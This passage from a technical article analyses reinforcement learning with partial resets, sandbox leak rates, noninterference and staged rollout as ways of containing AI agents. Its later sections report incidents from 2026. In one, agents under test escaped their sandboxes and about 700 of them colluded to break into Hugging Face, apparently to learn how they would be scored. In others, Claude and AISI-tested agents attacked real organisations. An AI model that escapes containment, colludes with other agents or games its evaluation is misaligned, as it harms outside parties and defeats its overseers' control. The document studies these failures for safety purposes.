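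Now suppose the customer excludes the company for only ten days after a violation. The agent tries one service and, if it was the wrong one, switches to the other for good. Its regret is at most 10 units, however large K is. Without a trap in the persistent part, the lower bound no longer holds.

The total damage is what counts. A day of pushy selling causes only a small loss on each later day, but that loss never fades, so it adds up.

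A learner can still learn well despite permanent changes if they have the right structure. Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, study options whose reward depends on how often the learner has used them. Each option's reward first rises, by smaller and smaller amounts, and may later fall. No reset undoes these changes, yet their algorithm, SPO, has sublinear policy regret if it observes the rewards without noise. For noisy rewards, they offer a method that works in experiments but isn't proven to have sublinear policy regret.

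SPO tries every option a few times and then estimates the most reward it could still get from each. It assumes that a rising reward will keep rising at its latest rate, up to the maximum of 1, and that a falling reward will fall no further. It then uses the option with the highest estimate and updates the estimates.

For example, suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0.10 at first and 0.01 more with each use until it reaches 0.90. The second option gives less than the first for its first 40 uses. After two uses of the second option, with 1,000 rounds left, SPO estimates that this option could still earn about 960 units and the first 500, so it continues with the second. Always using the second option for 1,000 rounds earns about 868 units, compared with 500 for the first. Lindner and colleagues found that standard algorithms, including one designed to minimize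 ordinary regret, fail in problems of this kind because they evaluate options by their early rewards.

This does not contradict the lower bound. In that model, the learner's total reward depends only on how many times it has used each option. Trying a bad option uses up a few rounds but does not reduce the reward available from the other options. But in the supplier example, a single offer through the wrong service makes the right service worthless too.

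## When is a partial reset as good as a complete one?

A partial reset can protect a learner as well as a complete one if the persistent part y cannot permanently lower the learner's later rewards. This may be because y has no effect on the task, because the agent cannot change y, because the effects of the agent's actions on y fade, or because someone can repair or replace what the agent has damaged. Each condition can support a sublinear regret bound, but each concerns the world outside the machine, so restoring the machine does not make it true.

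### The persistent part has no effect on the task

The simplest condition is that, for every x and a, the reward and the probabilities of the next x are the same for all values of y:

r(x, y, a) = r(x, a) and p(x′ | x, y, a) = p(x′ | x, a).

The resettable part is then its own MDP, and returning it to x₀ is a complete reset of that MDP. The episodic bound of order HS√(AT) therefore applies, where S is the number of states of x. This argument has no published source. The bound holds even if y changes irreversibly, provided the modeller leaves y out of the learner's state. If y has 1,000 possible values and the learner treats every pair (x, y) as a separate state, the bound becomes 1,000 times as large.

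Operators try to meet this condition when they let an agent write to a log it cannot read. The condition fails if the log fills the disk and stops the machine, or if an auditor reads the log and revokes the agent's email access.

The condition must also hold for the reward the operators care about, which may differ from the one in the model. Suppose the office agent's reward counts completed sales, and each customer buys only once. Misleading a customer then has no effect on later reward in the model, so the regret bound holds even though the company has deceived its customers.

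### The agent cannot influence the persistent part

Computer security has a precise definition of perfect isolation, called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it for a deterministic machine that several parties use. Let α be a sequence of actions by all parties, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the agent's actions. The agent does not interfere with an outside party if, for every α and every action b of that party,

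output(run(s₀, α), b) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), b).

Here run gives the state the machine reaches from s₀, and output gives what the outside party observes in response to b. The equation means that the outside party cannot tell from any experiment whether the agent has done anything.

Nobody can check this equation for every sequence. With only 10 actions, there are already 10²⁰ sequences of length 20. Rushby therefore proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which replaces sequences with single steps. The analyst first groups together the states that look identical to the outside party and then checks three things:

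- States that look identical give the outside party the same outputs.
- If two states look identical, they still do after the same action.
- An action by the agent never changes how the state looks to the outside party.

If all three hold, the analyst can delete the agent's actions from any sequence one at a time without changing what the outside party sees. For a machine with 1,000 states and 10 agent actions, the third check covers 10,000 cases.

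In an MDP, we can let two states look identical to the outside world when they have the same y. Since transitions are random, the condition has to concern probabilities:

p(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = p_X(x′ | x, y, a) · p_Y(y′ | y).

Theorists call such a y exogenous. It may influence x and the rewards, but the agent's actions do not influence it. For example, real share prices are exogenous to an agent that watches them and trades with simulated money.

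Irreversible changes in y then add nothing to regret, as the following argument shows. It has no published source. Because p_Y does not depend on the action, the persistent state y_k at the start of episode k has the same distribution under every policy. Let V*(y_k) be the highest expected reward for an episode that starts in (x₀, y_k), and V(π_k, y_k) the expected reward of the learner's policy. Over K episodes, the regret is

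E[V*(y₁) − V(π₁, y₁)] + … + E[V*(y_K) − V(π_K, y_K)].

The comparison policy is subject to the same changes as the learner. If the stock exchange closes permanently on day 100, the best policy also earns nothing afterwards, so the closure reduces the learner's reward without adding to its regret. Policy regret and ordinary regret are equal here, and the operators can safely evaluate the agent one episode at a time.

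Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, show how quickly a learner can improve in such environments. Their algorithm ExAVI knows the rewards and how the controllable part x reacts. It estimates only p_Y, from the changes it has observed, and in each episode it follows the policy that would be best if its estimates were exact. It needs no deliberate exploration, because y behaves in the same way whatever the agent does. With high probability, and up to logarithms, its regret is at most of order

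H²√(S_Y K) + H³S_Y²,

where S_Y is the number of values of y. The bound allows the environment to choose each episode's starting state, so it covers changes in y that carry over. For H = 10, S_Y = 20 and a million episodes, it is about 850,000, or 0.085 per step. Suppose x has 50 values and there are 4 actions. The corresponding bound for a standard algorithm that does not use this structure exceeds 4 billion, although no learner can lose more than 10 million.

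Noninterference removes the danger of traps, but the agent still has to learn how the outside world behaves. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs one-step problems with 2r outside states in which every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(rK). If the outside world keeps moving into new states, r grows along with K, and regret can be linear in K even though the agent caused none of the changes.

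The condition often holds only approximately. In one of Maran and colleagues' examples, an agent controls how much water a reservoir releases, while the weather determines the inflow. They point out that the water level can affect evaporation, and so the net inflow, unless the reservoir has nearly vertical walls or evaporation is negligible. In trading, a large order can move prices, though a small investor hardly affects them. Maran and colleagues cite earlier work in which this effect can be moved into the reward under mild assumptions.

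Operators can achieve noninterference by giving the office agent copies of incoming mail and current prices while keeping everything it writes inside the sandbox, but then the agent cannot answer a real customer. If a human reviewer forwards some of its messages, the agent influences the customer and the regret argument no longer applies. Isolation that holds only with high probability also does not meet the exact definition of noninterference.

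Rushby's main subject is systems in which one party may influence another only through a third. In his example, an encryption controller, the body of a message may reach the network only through the encryption unit. One could use the same kind of analysis to show that every email passes through the reviewer. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem. For the office agent, that problem is deciding which emails the reviewer should stop.

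### The persistent part forgets

If the agent does influence y, the effect may wear off. An environment is m-memory-bounded if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. With partial resets, a round is an episode, and m is the number of past episodes that still affect the outside world. In the supplier example, the customer never forgets a violation, so no finite m is large enough.

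Arora and colleagues turn an ordinary learning algorithm into one with low policy regret by making it change its mind less often. They divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds. The algorithm chooses one action per batch, repeats it τ times and then receives the average loss as if the batch had been a single round. Suppose its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J). If τ is larger than m, the policy regret compared with any fixed action is at most

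τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The bound includes τR(T/τ) because the algorithm makes about T/τ choices, and each unit of regret over these choices becomes τ units over the individual rounds. During the first m rounds of a batch, the environment may still be reacting to the previous batch, which can distort the comparison by at most m units per batch, or Tm/τ in total. After those m rounds, the environment reacts exactly as if the learner had used the current action from the start. An unfinished batch at the end adds at most τ.

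For two actions, the standard algorithm EXP3 has R(J) of about 3.11√J. The table gives the resulting bound for a million rounds, with τ chosen to make it as small as possible for each m. (These calculations have no published source.)

| Memory m | Batch length τ | Bound on the loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 7,300 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 140,000 | 2.0 |

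The bound in the last row is above 1, so it is uninformative. For two actions, the best bound per round depends only on the ratio of m to T, and it falls below 1 once the run is about 75 times as long as the memory. If a customer's annoyance lasts ten working days and the agent makes one decision a day, that takes about three years. An agent with more specific knowledge can do far better. In the supplier example with a ten-day exclusion, it loses at most 10 units.

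The learner does not have to know m. Arora and colleagues also give a batch length τ that depends only on T and the number of actions, and with it, policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). For a million rounds and two actions, τ is 47. The bound for m = 10 is then 0.23 per round instead of 0.09. For m = 1,000, the theorem does not apply until T reaches about 10 billion, because τ has to exceed m.

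Operators can try to limit how long past actions affect the outside world, for instance by agreeing with a customer that complaints expire after 30 days. Such measures fail if one party keeps its own records or if small effects add up forever, as in the pushy selling example. Testing cannot fully settle whether a measure works, because a customer who has not reacted for 100 days may still react on the 101st.

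Arora extends the approach to Markov games in which the learner sees only part of the state and the opponent reacts to the learner's last m policies. The algorithm keeps a set of models of the game that fit its data, picks the most favourable one and follows the best policy for it. It keeps each policy for a limited number of episodes, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on, but stops earlier if the model no longer fits the data. After each change of policy, it discards the data from the first m − 1 episodes, when the opponent is still adjusting.

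The schedule causes about 21 of these policy changes in a million episodes. For m = 1,000, the adjustment periods after them take up about 21,000 episodes, or 2% of the run. Early stops add more changes, but Arora proves that the total regret they add does not exceed the order of the main term. For fixed m and fixed properties of the game, the policy regret is of order √T up to logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a better order in T.

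A variant of the result covers memory that fades but never disappears completely. If the weight of each past policy shrinks by a factor of γ per episode, the learner waits about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes after each change. For T = 1,000,000 episodes, the wait is 146 episodes when γ = 0.9 and 1,451 when γ = 0.99.

These faster rates require further assumptions. A small change in the learner's policy must cause only a small change in the opponent's response, which excludes a customer who leaves as soon as the share of wrong prices exceeds 5%. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state, and the true game must be among the models it considers. Finding the most favourable model and its best policy can take an impractical amount of computation.

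### Approximate resets through the agent's own behaviour

The agent may be able to speed up forgetting by following a fixed routine between episodes. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, study a learner that cannot observe the state and never receives a reset. They describe its situation by a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. A routine is an (ε, k)-approximate reset if, for any two initial beliefs B₁ and B₂, the expected beliefs after k steps of the routine satisfy

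‖B₁′ − B₂′‖₁ ≤ ε.

The left side sums the absolute differences in probability over all states, so it is 2 for beliefs that share no possible states and 0 for identical beliefs. If ε is small, the past has almost no influence on the learner's current state.

Repeating the routine reduces the error quickly. If one run multiplies any difference between beliefs by at most ε, ℓ runs multiply it by at most ε^ℓ. With ε = ½, ten runs reduce the difference to less than a thousandth of its original size. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that random actions with random pauses form an approximate reset in every connected POMDP, the partially observed counterpart of a communicating MDP.

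Their algorithm runs the routine before trying each strategy for t steps, so it tests all strategies from nearly the same starting point. It then uses the best strategy, still running the routine between uses, and gradually increases t. Suppose one run of the routine takes 100 steps and halves the error, and the learner wants an error of 1/t. It needs about 1,400 steps of resetting for t = 10,000, but only about 2,000 for t = 1,000,000. The share of time it spends on resets therefore goes to zero, and in every connected POMDP its average reward approaches the best possible with probability 1. The number of steps a more efficient version needs to come close to this reward doesn't depend on the number of states, but it is exponential in the time the best strategy needs to approach its average reward.

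The office agent's operators could have it send only routine messages for a few weeks after each experiment. This fails if the environment is not connected. In the heaven and hell example, a learner in heaven and one in hell stay there whatever routine they follow, so the difference between their beliefs remains 2. The existence of an approximate reset is not enough either. If hell were the only place without an exit, a routine that always led there would erase every influence of the past, and all later reward with it. (These two examples have no published source.)

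### The agent can repair the persistent part

Damage that does not fade may still be reparable. Suppose that from every state the agent can reach, some policy returns the persistent part to its initial state y₀ within R steps on average, and that a reset then returns x to x₀ in one step. Let L be the longest expected time that the fastest policy needs to reach any of these states from (x₀, y₀). By the same argument as for a complete reset, with the repair as an extra first step, the diameter of the combined process satisfies

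D ≤ R + 1 + L.

The combined process is therefore communicating, and UCRL2's regret bound DS√(AT) applies, with S counting all reachable pairs (x, y). This derivation has no published source. Slow repairs weaken the bound by increasing D, but a bound based on the bias span weakens less if the agent keeps collecting reward during the repair.

Operators who count on compensating actions, such as refunds and corrections, rely on this condition. They assume that from every state the agent might cause, some sequence of these actions leads to a state as good for all later business as the original. A one-time cancellation fee does not break the guarantee, because it is part of the cost of the repair.

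The assumption fails if each mistake causes a small loss that no correction can undo. If every wrong date permanently lowers a customer's orders by 0.01 units a day, 20 mistakes lower them by 0.2 units a day, even after all 20 are corrected. The assumption also fails if the repair requires a third party's help and that party stops cooperating.

An agent can also learn to undo its own changes. *Leave no Trace* jointly trains a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting conditions. The method assumes that some policy can reset from at least one reachable state with the highest reward. Before the forward policy takes an action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the agent asks for a manual reset.

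In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, this method eventually achieved the same reward as ordinary training while using half as many manual resets. In a small grid environment, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task.

These experiments show that an agent can learn to avoid states from which it could not return, but not that it can do so without a complete reset available as a backup. According to the paper, the agent must visit a dangerous state or a similar one, and need a manual reset, before it can learn to avoid that state. In the simulator, a manual reset restored everything. If the damage is in y and nobody can undo it, the first visit may cause the permanent loss.

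The agent also needs a way to tell whether a reset has succeeded. In the puck task, the reset reward depends on the distance between the puck and its starting position. A real robot could put the puck back exactly and still leave a scratch on the table that deflects later pushes. The reset policy would then receive full reward for a partial reset.

### Every reset leads to a workable state

Sometimes nobody repairs the damage, but the operators can still put the agent in a position where it can work. Nguyen and Cheng state such a condition in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*. For any sequence of starting states s₁, …, s_K, there must be a single policy π such that

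P_π(the agent needs a reset in episode k | it starts in s_k) = 0 for every k.

With a partial reset, this means that once the machine is back in its saved state x₀, there is always a way to continue without another reset, whatever the agent has done to y. The agent does not know in advance which states require a reset.

Their method treats learning as a game between two players. One chooses a policy π for each episode to maximize

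(expected reward of π) − λ · (probability that π needs a reset),

and the other sets the price λ, raising it when it expects resets. Nguyen and Cheng prove that if both players have sublinear regret in this game, then the agent's regret and its number of resets are also sublinear. The proof uses the fact that one policy is best for all starting states. In each state, this policy rules out every action that increases the lowest achievable probability of a reset, and it maximizes reward among the remaining actions. If the operators instead tolerated a small probability of resets, the best policy could depend on where the episode began.

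For environments that are linear in d known features, they give an algorithm whose regret and number of resets are both at most of order

(B + 1)√(d³H⁴K)

with high probability, up to logarithms, where B limits how large the price has to be. They also assume that the right price is linear in known features of the starting state. In an environment given by a plain list of S states and A actions, d³ becomes S³A³. For 20 states, 4 actions and H = 10, the bound on resets falls below one per episode only after about 5 billion episodes, even without B, constants and logarithms. With d = 5 features, this happens after about 1.25 million episodes.

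The regret in this theorem compares policies from the starting states that the learner has produced. Nguyen and Cheng justify this by requiring a reset whenever the agent enters a bad state without an exit, so that it cannot keep its regret low by staying there. But y can also get worse without triggering a reset. In the pushy selling example, the agent could have no resets and no regret in this sense, even as customers buy less every day.

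This gap closes if we also assume that the most a reset-free policy can earn in an episode differs by at most η between possible starting states. A reset-free alternative followed from the beginning could then gain at most η per episode from better starting states, so the policy regret against it is at most the regret in the theorem plus ηK. This derivation has no published source. For η = 0, the √K bound carries over, while η = 0.01 may add up to 100 units of regret over 10,000 episodes.

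In robotics, operators can try to meet this condition by putting back the fallen blocks as well as the arm. For the office agent, they could assign a new customer of similar value whenever it loses one, but only while new customers remain. The theorem allows the number of resets to grow with √K, so it does not guarantee that any finite supply will last.

The table omits constants, logarithms and, for Markov games, the dependence on m.

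| Condition on the persistent part | Classical assumption it restores | Rate | How one could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no effect on rewards or on the resettable part | Episodic reset | HS√(AT), with S counting only resettable states | Run the same policy with different values of y and compare the results |
| The agent cannot influence it | Episodic reset with starting states that the outside world chooses | H²√(S_Y K) + H³S_Y² if the agent knows the rewards and how x reacts (Maran and colleagues) | Examine single steps with the unwinding conditions (Rushby) |
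| It forgets after m episodes | Recoverability | T^(2/3) compared with fixed actions (Arora and colleagues); √T in some Markov games (Arora) | Inspect deletion rules and look for delayed reactions; tests cannot exclude a longer memory |
| A routine erases the influence of the past, and the environment is connected | Communicating environment, without observing the full state | Best average reward in the limit (Even-Dar and colleagues) | Run the routine after different histories and compare what follows |
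| The agent can repair it within R steps on average | Communicating environment with finite diameter | DS√(AT), with D ≤ R + 1 + L | Rehearse each repair and confirm that third parties will cooperate |
| Every reset leaves a way to work without further resets, and starting states are equally valuable | Episodic reset to a workable state | √K for both regret and resets in linear environments (*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*) | After each kind of reset, test a known policy and compare its earnings with those before the damage |

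## What can leaky isolation and staged rollout guarantee for a limited time?

With perfect isolation, restoring the agent's machine would protect the agent from traps as well as a complete reset does, but real sandboxes sometimes fail. If they fail rarely enough, operators still have a guarantee, but only for a limited number of episodes. That number depends on the leak rate, the probability per episode that the agent changes the persistent part y despite the sandbox.

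### A bound for K episodes

The bounds in this subsection have no published source. Suppose that, as long as nothing has leaked, the probability of a leak in the next episode is at most e, whatever policy the agent follows. The probability that K episodes pass without a leak is then at least (1 − e)^K, so

P(at least one leak in K episodes) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^K ≤ Ke.

The agent can push the outside world into a trap only by changing it, so the agent's probability of entering a trap within K episodes is also at most Ke.

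To bound the loss, suppose that every leak destroys all later reward. A leak in episode k then costs at most the reward of that episode and of the K − k episodes after it. The first leak happens in episode k with probability at most e, so the expected loss, measured in episodes of reward, is at most

e · [K + (K − 1) + … + 1] = eK(K + 1)/2 ≈ eK²/2.

The loss grows with the square of K because a longer run has more chances to leak and more reward to lose when it does. With e = 0.00001, the risk of a leak over 1,000 episodes is at most 1%, and the expected loss is at most 5 episodes of reward. Over 100,000 episodes, the risk can reach 63%.

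Until the first leak, each reset restores everything the agent has changed, so the episodic regret bounds apply. For e = 0.00001, the table adds the possible loss from leaks to the √K episodes of reward that the learner is assumed to lose under perfect isolation.

| Episodes K | Chance of a leak, at most | Loss from learning | Loss from leaks, at most | Total loss per episode, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
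| 100 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 32 | 5 | 0.037 |
| 2,150 | 2.1% | 46 | 23 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 100 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 316 | 50,000 | 0.50 |

The total loss per episode is lowest at about 2,150 episodes. Shorter runs give the agent little time to benefit from what it learns, while in longer runs the added loss from leaks outweighs the benefit of further learning. A leak rate 1,000 times lower would make the best run length 100 times as long and cut the loss per episode to a tenth. To keep the loss from leaks below √K over a million episodes, the leak rate would have to be at most one in 500 million.

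These figures compare the agent with one in a perfect sandbox. The agent's regret may be smaller, because regret compares it with the best policy in the same leaky sandbox, which may leak too. If every policy leaked at the same rate, leaks would add nothing to regret, even though the company would still lose its customers.

The guarantee lasts longer if a leak's effects on the outside world fade. If a leak affects only about the next 100 episodes and e = 0.00001, the expected loss is at most about 0.001 per episode, however long the run is.

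### How could operators know the leak rate?

Suppose the operators test the agent n times and find no leak. If the leak rate were e, the probability of this result would be (1 − e)^n, which is below 5% when e is larger than about 3/n. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 0.00001, they need about 300,000 tests without a leak.

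Keeping the risk of a leak to at most 1% over K episodes requires a leak rate of at most 0.01/K per episode. Establishing that rate takes about 300K clean runs, or 300 tests for every episode of use. The tests can also cause the leaks they are meant to rule out. If the true rate is 0.00001, the chance of at least one leak during 300,000 tests is 95%. The operators therefore need a second barrier around the tests, or a test environment from which a leak can't reach anything real.

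Even then, the estimate holds only for the policy they tested. Suppose an update changes the agent's behaviour in only a fraction d of episodes. The leak rate in those episodes is unknown, so the overall rate may be as high as e + d. If e = 0.00001 and d = 0.01, the new rate could be 0.01001, about 1,000 times the tested rate. (This derivation has no published source.) An agent that keeps learning changes its policy repeatedly. The operators could freeze the policy after testing, but the agent would then stop learning, and the regret bounds apply to agents that learn.

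The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and that someone notices every leak. If reviewers notice only half of all leaks, n apparently clean runs support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If leaks come from errors in setting up the test environments, 300,000 runs in 30 environments amount to only 30 independent checks, which show that at most about 10% of such environments are faulty.

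### Failures of isolation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but a report from the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

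The bound Ke doesn't require independent episodes, but e has to hold given everything that has already happened, including what other agents have learned. If one agent finds a way out and shares it, the leak rate of all the others rises at once. Running agents in parallel also shortens the time the guarantee lasts, because episodes accumulate faster. At one episode a day each, 1,200 agents complete 100,000 episodes in 84 days.

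Leaking may also help an agent earn reward. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. If leaking does increase reward, training can raise the leak rate, making an estimate from before training too low.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. A rule-of-three estimate that counted the runs with those signs as clean would have been wrong.

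The breach led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but it is not the leak rate of any particular agent, because the runs involved several models and many tasks, and four of the six runs with break-ins came from the same test scenario.

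The count also depended on a retrospective search. Anthropic found the three incidents only in July, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that this incident was found in test sessions that the first review had missed.

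The four incidents probably had a common cause. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a single outside partner built all four evaluations. Hundreds of thousands of clean runs in environments from other sources would have been little evidence about this partner's.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them broke out of the sandbox, so this 8% is not a sandbox leak rate.

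The figure concerns what agents do when they already have a way out. Suppose a configuration error opens a sandbox in one episode out of 10,000, and an agent with an open connection takes harmful action 8% of the time. The rate of harmful leaks is then 8 per million episodes. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the opening does not depend on the agent. At OpenAI, the agents themselves circumvented the controls, and an agent persistent enough to find an opening may also be more likely to use it.

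The rate also varied widely between models in AISI's runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with such actions, out of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one, out of its 35. The other five models took no such action in 44 attempts. These figures are only a rough guide because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on the internet.

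A rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Operators who replace the model therefore need new tests, even if the sandbox stays the same.

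### Staged rollout uses each new user as a fresh start

In a staged rollout, operators release a new version to a small share of users, the canary, and then to larger shares if they see no harm. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) mentions that Apple's App Store offers a fixed 7-day schedule for app updates and Google Play a more flexible one. A rollout does not undo harm that has already happened. If the new version of the office agent offends a customer in the canary, withdrawing it does not repair the relationship, but the operators can still spare the customers it has not reached.

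The persistent part now consists of one component for each user, y = (y₁, …, y_N), and the new version cannot affect a user's component before it reaches that user. Each user it has not reached therefore provides another attempt from the same starting state, as a reset would. Unlike a reset, each user provides only one such attempt.

Suppose a company has 10,000 customers like the one in the supplier example, all with the same rule about mailing services. If the operators choose one service for all customers at once, they lose half the reward on average in the worse case. If they try service A with 100 customers and it turns out to be wrong, they lose those 100 and use service B for the other 9,900.

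The company then loses 1% of its reward, apart from the short delay for the other customers. Its regret still grows linearly with time, because the 100 customers never return. But it can be sublinear in the number of users. With N customers and a canary of √N, the company loses only √N of them. (This argument has no published source.)

The argument assumes that the canary is informative about the other customers. If each customer had an independent rule about which service to use, the canary would not help, and the company would lose half of the remaining customers on average. Companies usually choose the customers for each stage at random, so that the canary resembles the rest.

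In general, a rollout limits the loss from a harmful version to n₁ · M, where n₁ is the number of users in the first stage and M is the most that any user can lose. This requires three conditions:

- The harm stays with the user who receives the new version.
- The harm shows, and the operators notice it, before the next stage begins.
- The maximum harm M per user is known.

With 100 customers in the canary and a maximum harm of $500 per customer, the company can lose at most $50,000. Releasing the same version to all 10,000 customers at once could cost it $5 million.

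Some versions harm only a few users, so the canary may contain none of them. Suppose a version harms each user with probability p. A canary of 100 users shows no harm with probability (1 − p)^100, and a full release then harms about 9,900p more users. For p = 1%, the canary shows no harm 37% of the time, and the expected number of additional victims is about 36. This is about the highest expected number for any p, because more frequent harm usually appears in the canary and rarer harm affects fewer people. (These calculations have no published source.) The expected number of people affected by rare harm therefore remains small if the harm shows promptly.

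### Harm that shows after the next stage

Delayed harm is more dangerous because the new version reaches more customers before the harm appears. For example, the operators might release it to 1% of customers on day 0, 5% on day 7, 25% on day 14 and everyone on day 21.

| Days until the harm shows | Customers reached by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 100% |

If the harm takes 30 days to appear, the operators first see it on day 30, nine days after the version has reached everyone. Stopping the rollout then can't prevent any exposure, so the possible loss is $5 million, the same as without stages. Similarly, if an app update causes harm that takes more than a week to appear, Apple's 7-day schedule releases the update to all users before anyone sees the harm.

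If harm takes 30 days to show up, the stages have to be more than 30 days apart to limit it to 1% of customers. With 31-day intervals, the full release takes 93 days. Li and colleagues point out that releasing good features slowly also loses some of their benefit. If the new version is better by 1 unit per customer per day, the weekly schedule loses about 188,000 units compared with an immediate release to all 10,000 customers, and the 31-day schedule loses about 834,000.

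A version can look good at first because its damage builds up slowly. Experimenters use the term carryover when earlier treatment affects later results. In the earlier example, pushy selling initially earns 70 units a day and honest selling earns 60, but each pushy day lowers earnings on every later day by 1 unit. The following calculations apply these figures to each group of customers and do not come from a published source.

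After 7 days, pushy selling has earned 469 units from the canary, compared with 420 for honest selling. After 14 days the totals are 889 and 840, and after 21 days both are 1,260. An operator who looks only at total earnings sees no reason to stop the rollout before the new version reaches everyone on day 21. After that, pushy selling falls further behind every day.

Daily earnings from the canary reveal the problem sooner, since they fall below 60 on the 12th day. But the average over all customers with the new version can hide the decline. On the 14th day, the canary earns 57 units, while the customers who joined a week later earn 64. The later group is four times as large, so the average is 62.6, which is still more than honest selling earns. Operators should therefore compare groups by how long they have used the new version.

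Alternating between two versions with the same customers is even more misleading. If the agent alternates daily between pushy and honest selling, the pushy days earn an average of 58 units over 50 days and the honest days earn 47. Yet honest selling every day would earn 60, and pushy selling every day would earn 45.5. The experiment makes honest selling look worse because the pushy days reduce what the honest days after them earn.

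If such effects faded after m days, the experimenters could use each version for longer and discard the first m days after every switch, much as learners do in environments where the effects of past actions fade. In this example the effects never fade, so no waiting period is long enough. Testing each version on a separate group of customers avoids the distortion, provided the customers don't influence each other.

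### Choosing stages under a risk budget

Li and colleagues developed an algorithm that decides how many users to include at each stage. In every stage, the operators give the new version to m_t randomly chosen users while the others keep the old one. Let Y_i(1) be the outcome for user i with the new version and Y_i(0) the outcome with the old one. The cost of stage t is

r_t = Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)],

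where the sum runs over the users who receive the new version. It is negative if the new version does worse. The operators set a budget B below zero and a tolerance δ, and require that the total R_T = r₁ + … + r_T satisfy

P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ.

During a staged rollout, no one can observe how a user with the new version would have fared with the old one, so the algorithm estimates this from the users who keep the old version.

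The proof divides the tolerance among the stages. If the first t − 1 stages have not used up the budget, stage t may do so with probability at most Δ_t. Therefore

P(R_t > B) ≥ (1 − Δ_t) · P(R_(t−1) > B),

and the probability of staying within the budget throughout is at least the product of all the factors 1 − Δ_t. This is the same multiplication as in the bound for a leaky sandbox. For ten stages and a total tolerance of 5%, each stage may have a tolerance of about 0.51%.

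Before each stage, the algorithm uses the means and variances of past outcomes to predict the distribution of the total cost. It then gives the new version to the largest number of users, m_t, that keeps the predicted risk within Δ_t, up to half of the users available in that stage. If no number qualifies, nobody receives the new version. Operators can also hold back part of the budget for later stages, which is useful if they expect to change the product during the rollout.

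The guarantee assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another user and that outcomes are independent across users and stages. It also assumes that the average effect of the new version stays about the same or improves from stage to stage, and that the variance estimates are not too low. In simulations with ten stages of 500 users each, a budget of −500 and a tolerance of 5%, the algorithm exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs. This held for four kinds of outcomes, including yes-or-no outcomes and those with occasional extreme values.

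In a fifth simulation, the average effect fell by 1 unit at every stage, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance because it chose the next stage from past results, which were always better than what followed. The effect of pushy selling compared with honest selling also falls over time, from +10 units on the first day to −39 on the 50th. Harm that appears after 30 days is also missing from the early results, so the algorithm would expand the release too quickly. The mathematical limit on risk holds only if the operators have chosen stages long enough for the harm to show.

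Li and colleagues show that the operators can keep the total risk within a fixed tolerance over infinitely many stages by allowing stage t a risk of Δ_t = (γ/t)², with a suitable constant γ. For a total tolerance of 5%, γ is about 0.176, which allows a risk of 3.1% in the first stage, 0.77% in the second and 0.03% in the tenth.

The same schedule would give a leaky sandbox a permanent guarantee if its leak rate fell as quickly. By episode 1,000, the rate would have to be about 0.00000003, which requires roughly 100 million clean test runs by the rule of three. An operator can reduce a stage's risk by including fewer users, or none, but has no comparable way to make a sandbox leak less with every episode. (This comparison has no published source.)

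Limiting the number of users also does not protect people who are not users. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model for internal use only. It harmed an outside company before OpenAI had released it to any customers, so even the smallest canary release would have started too late to prevent the harm.

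## Can practice in a sandbox reveal traps before deployment?

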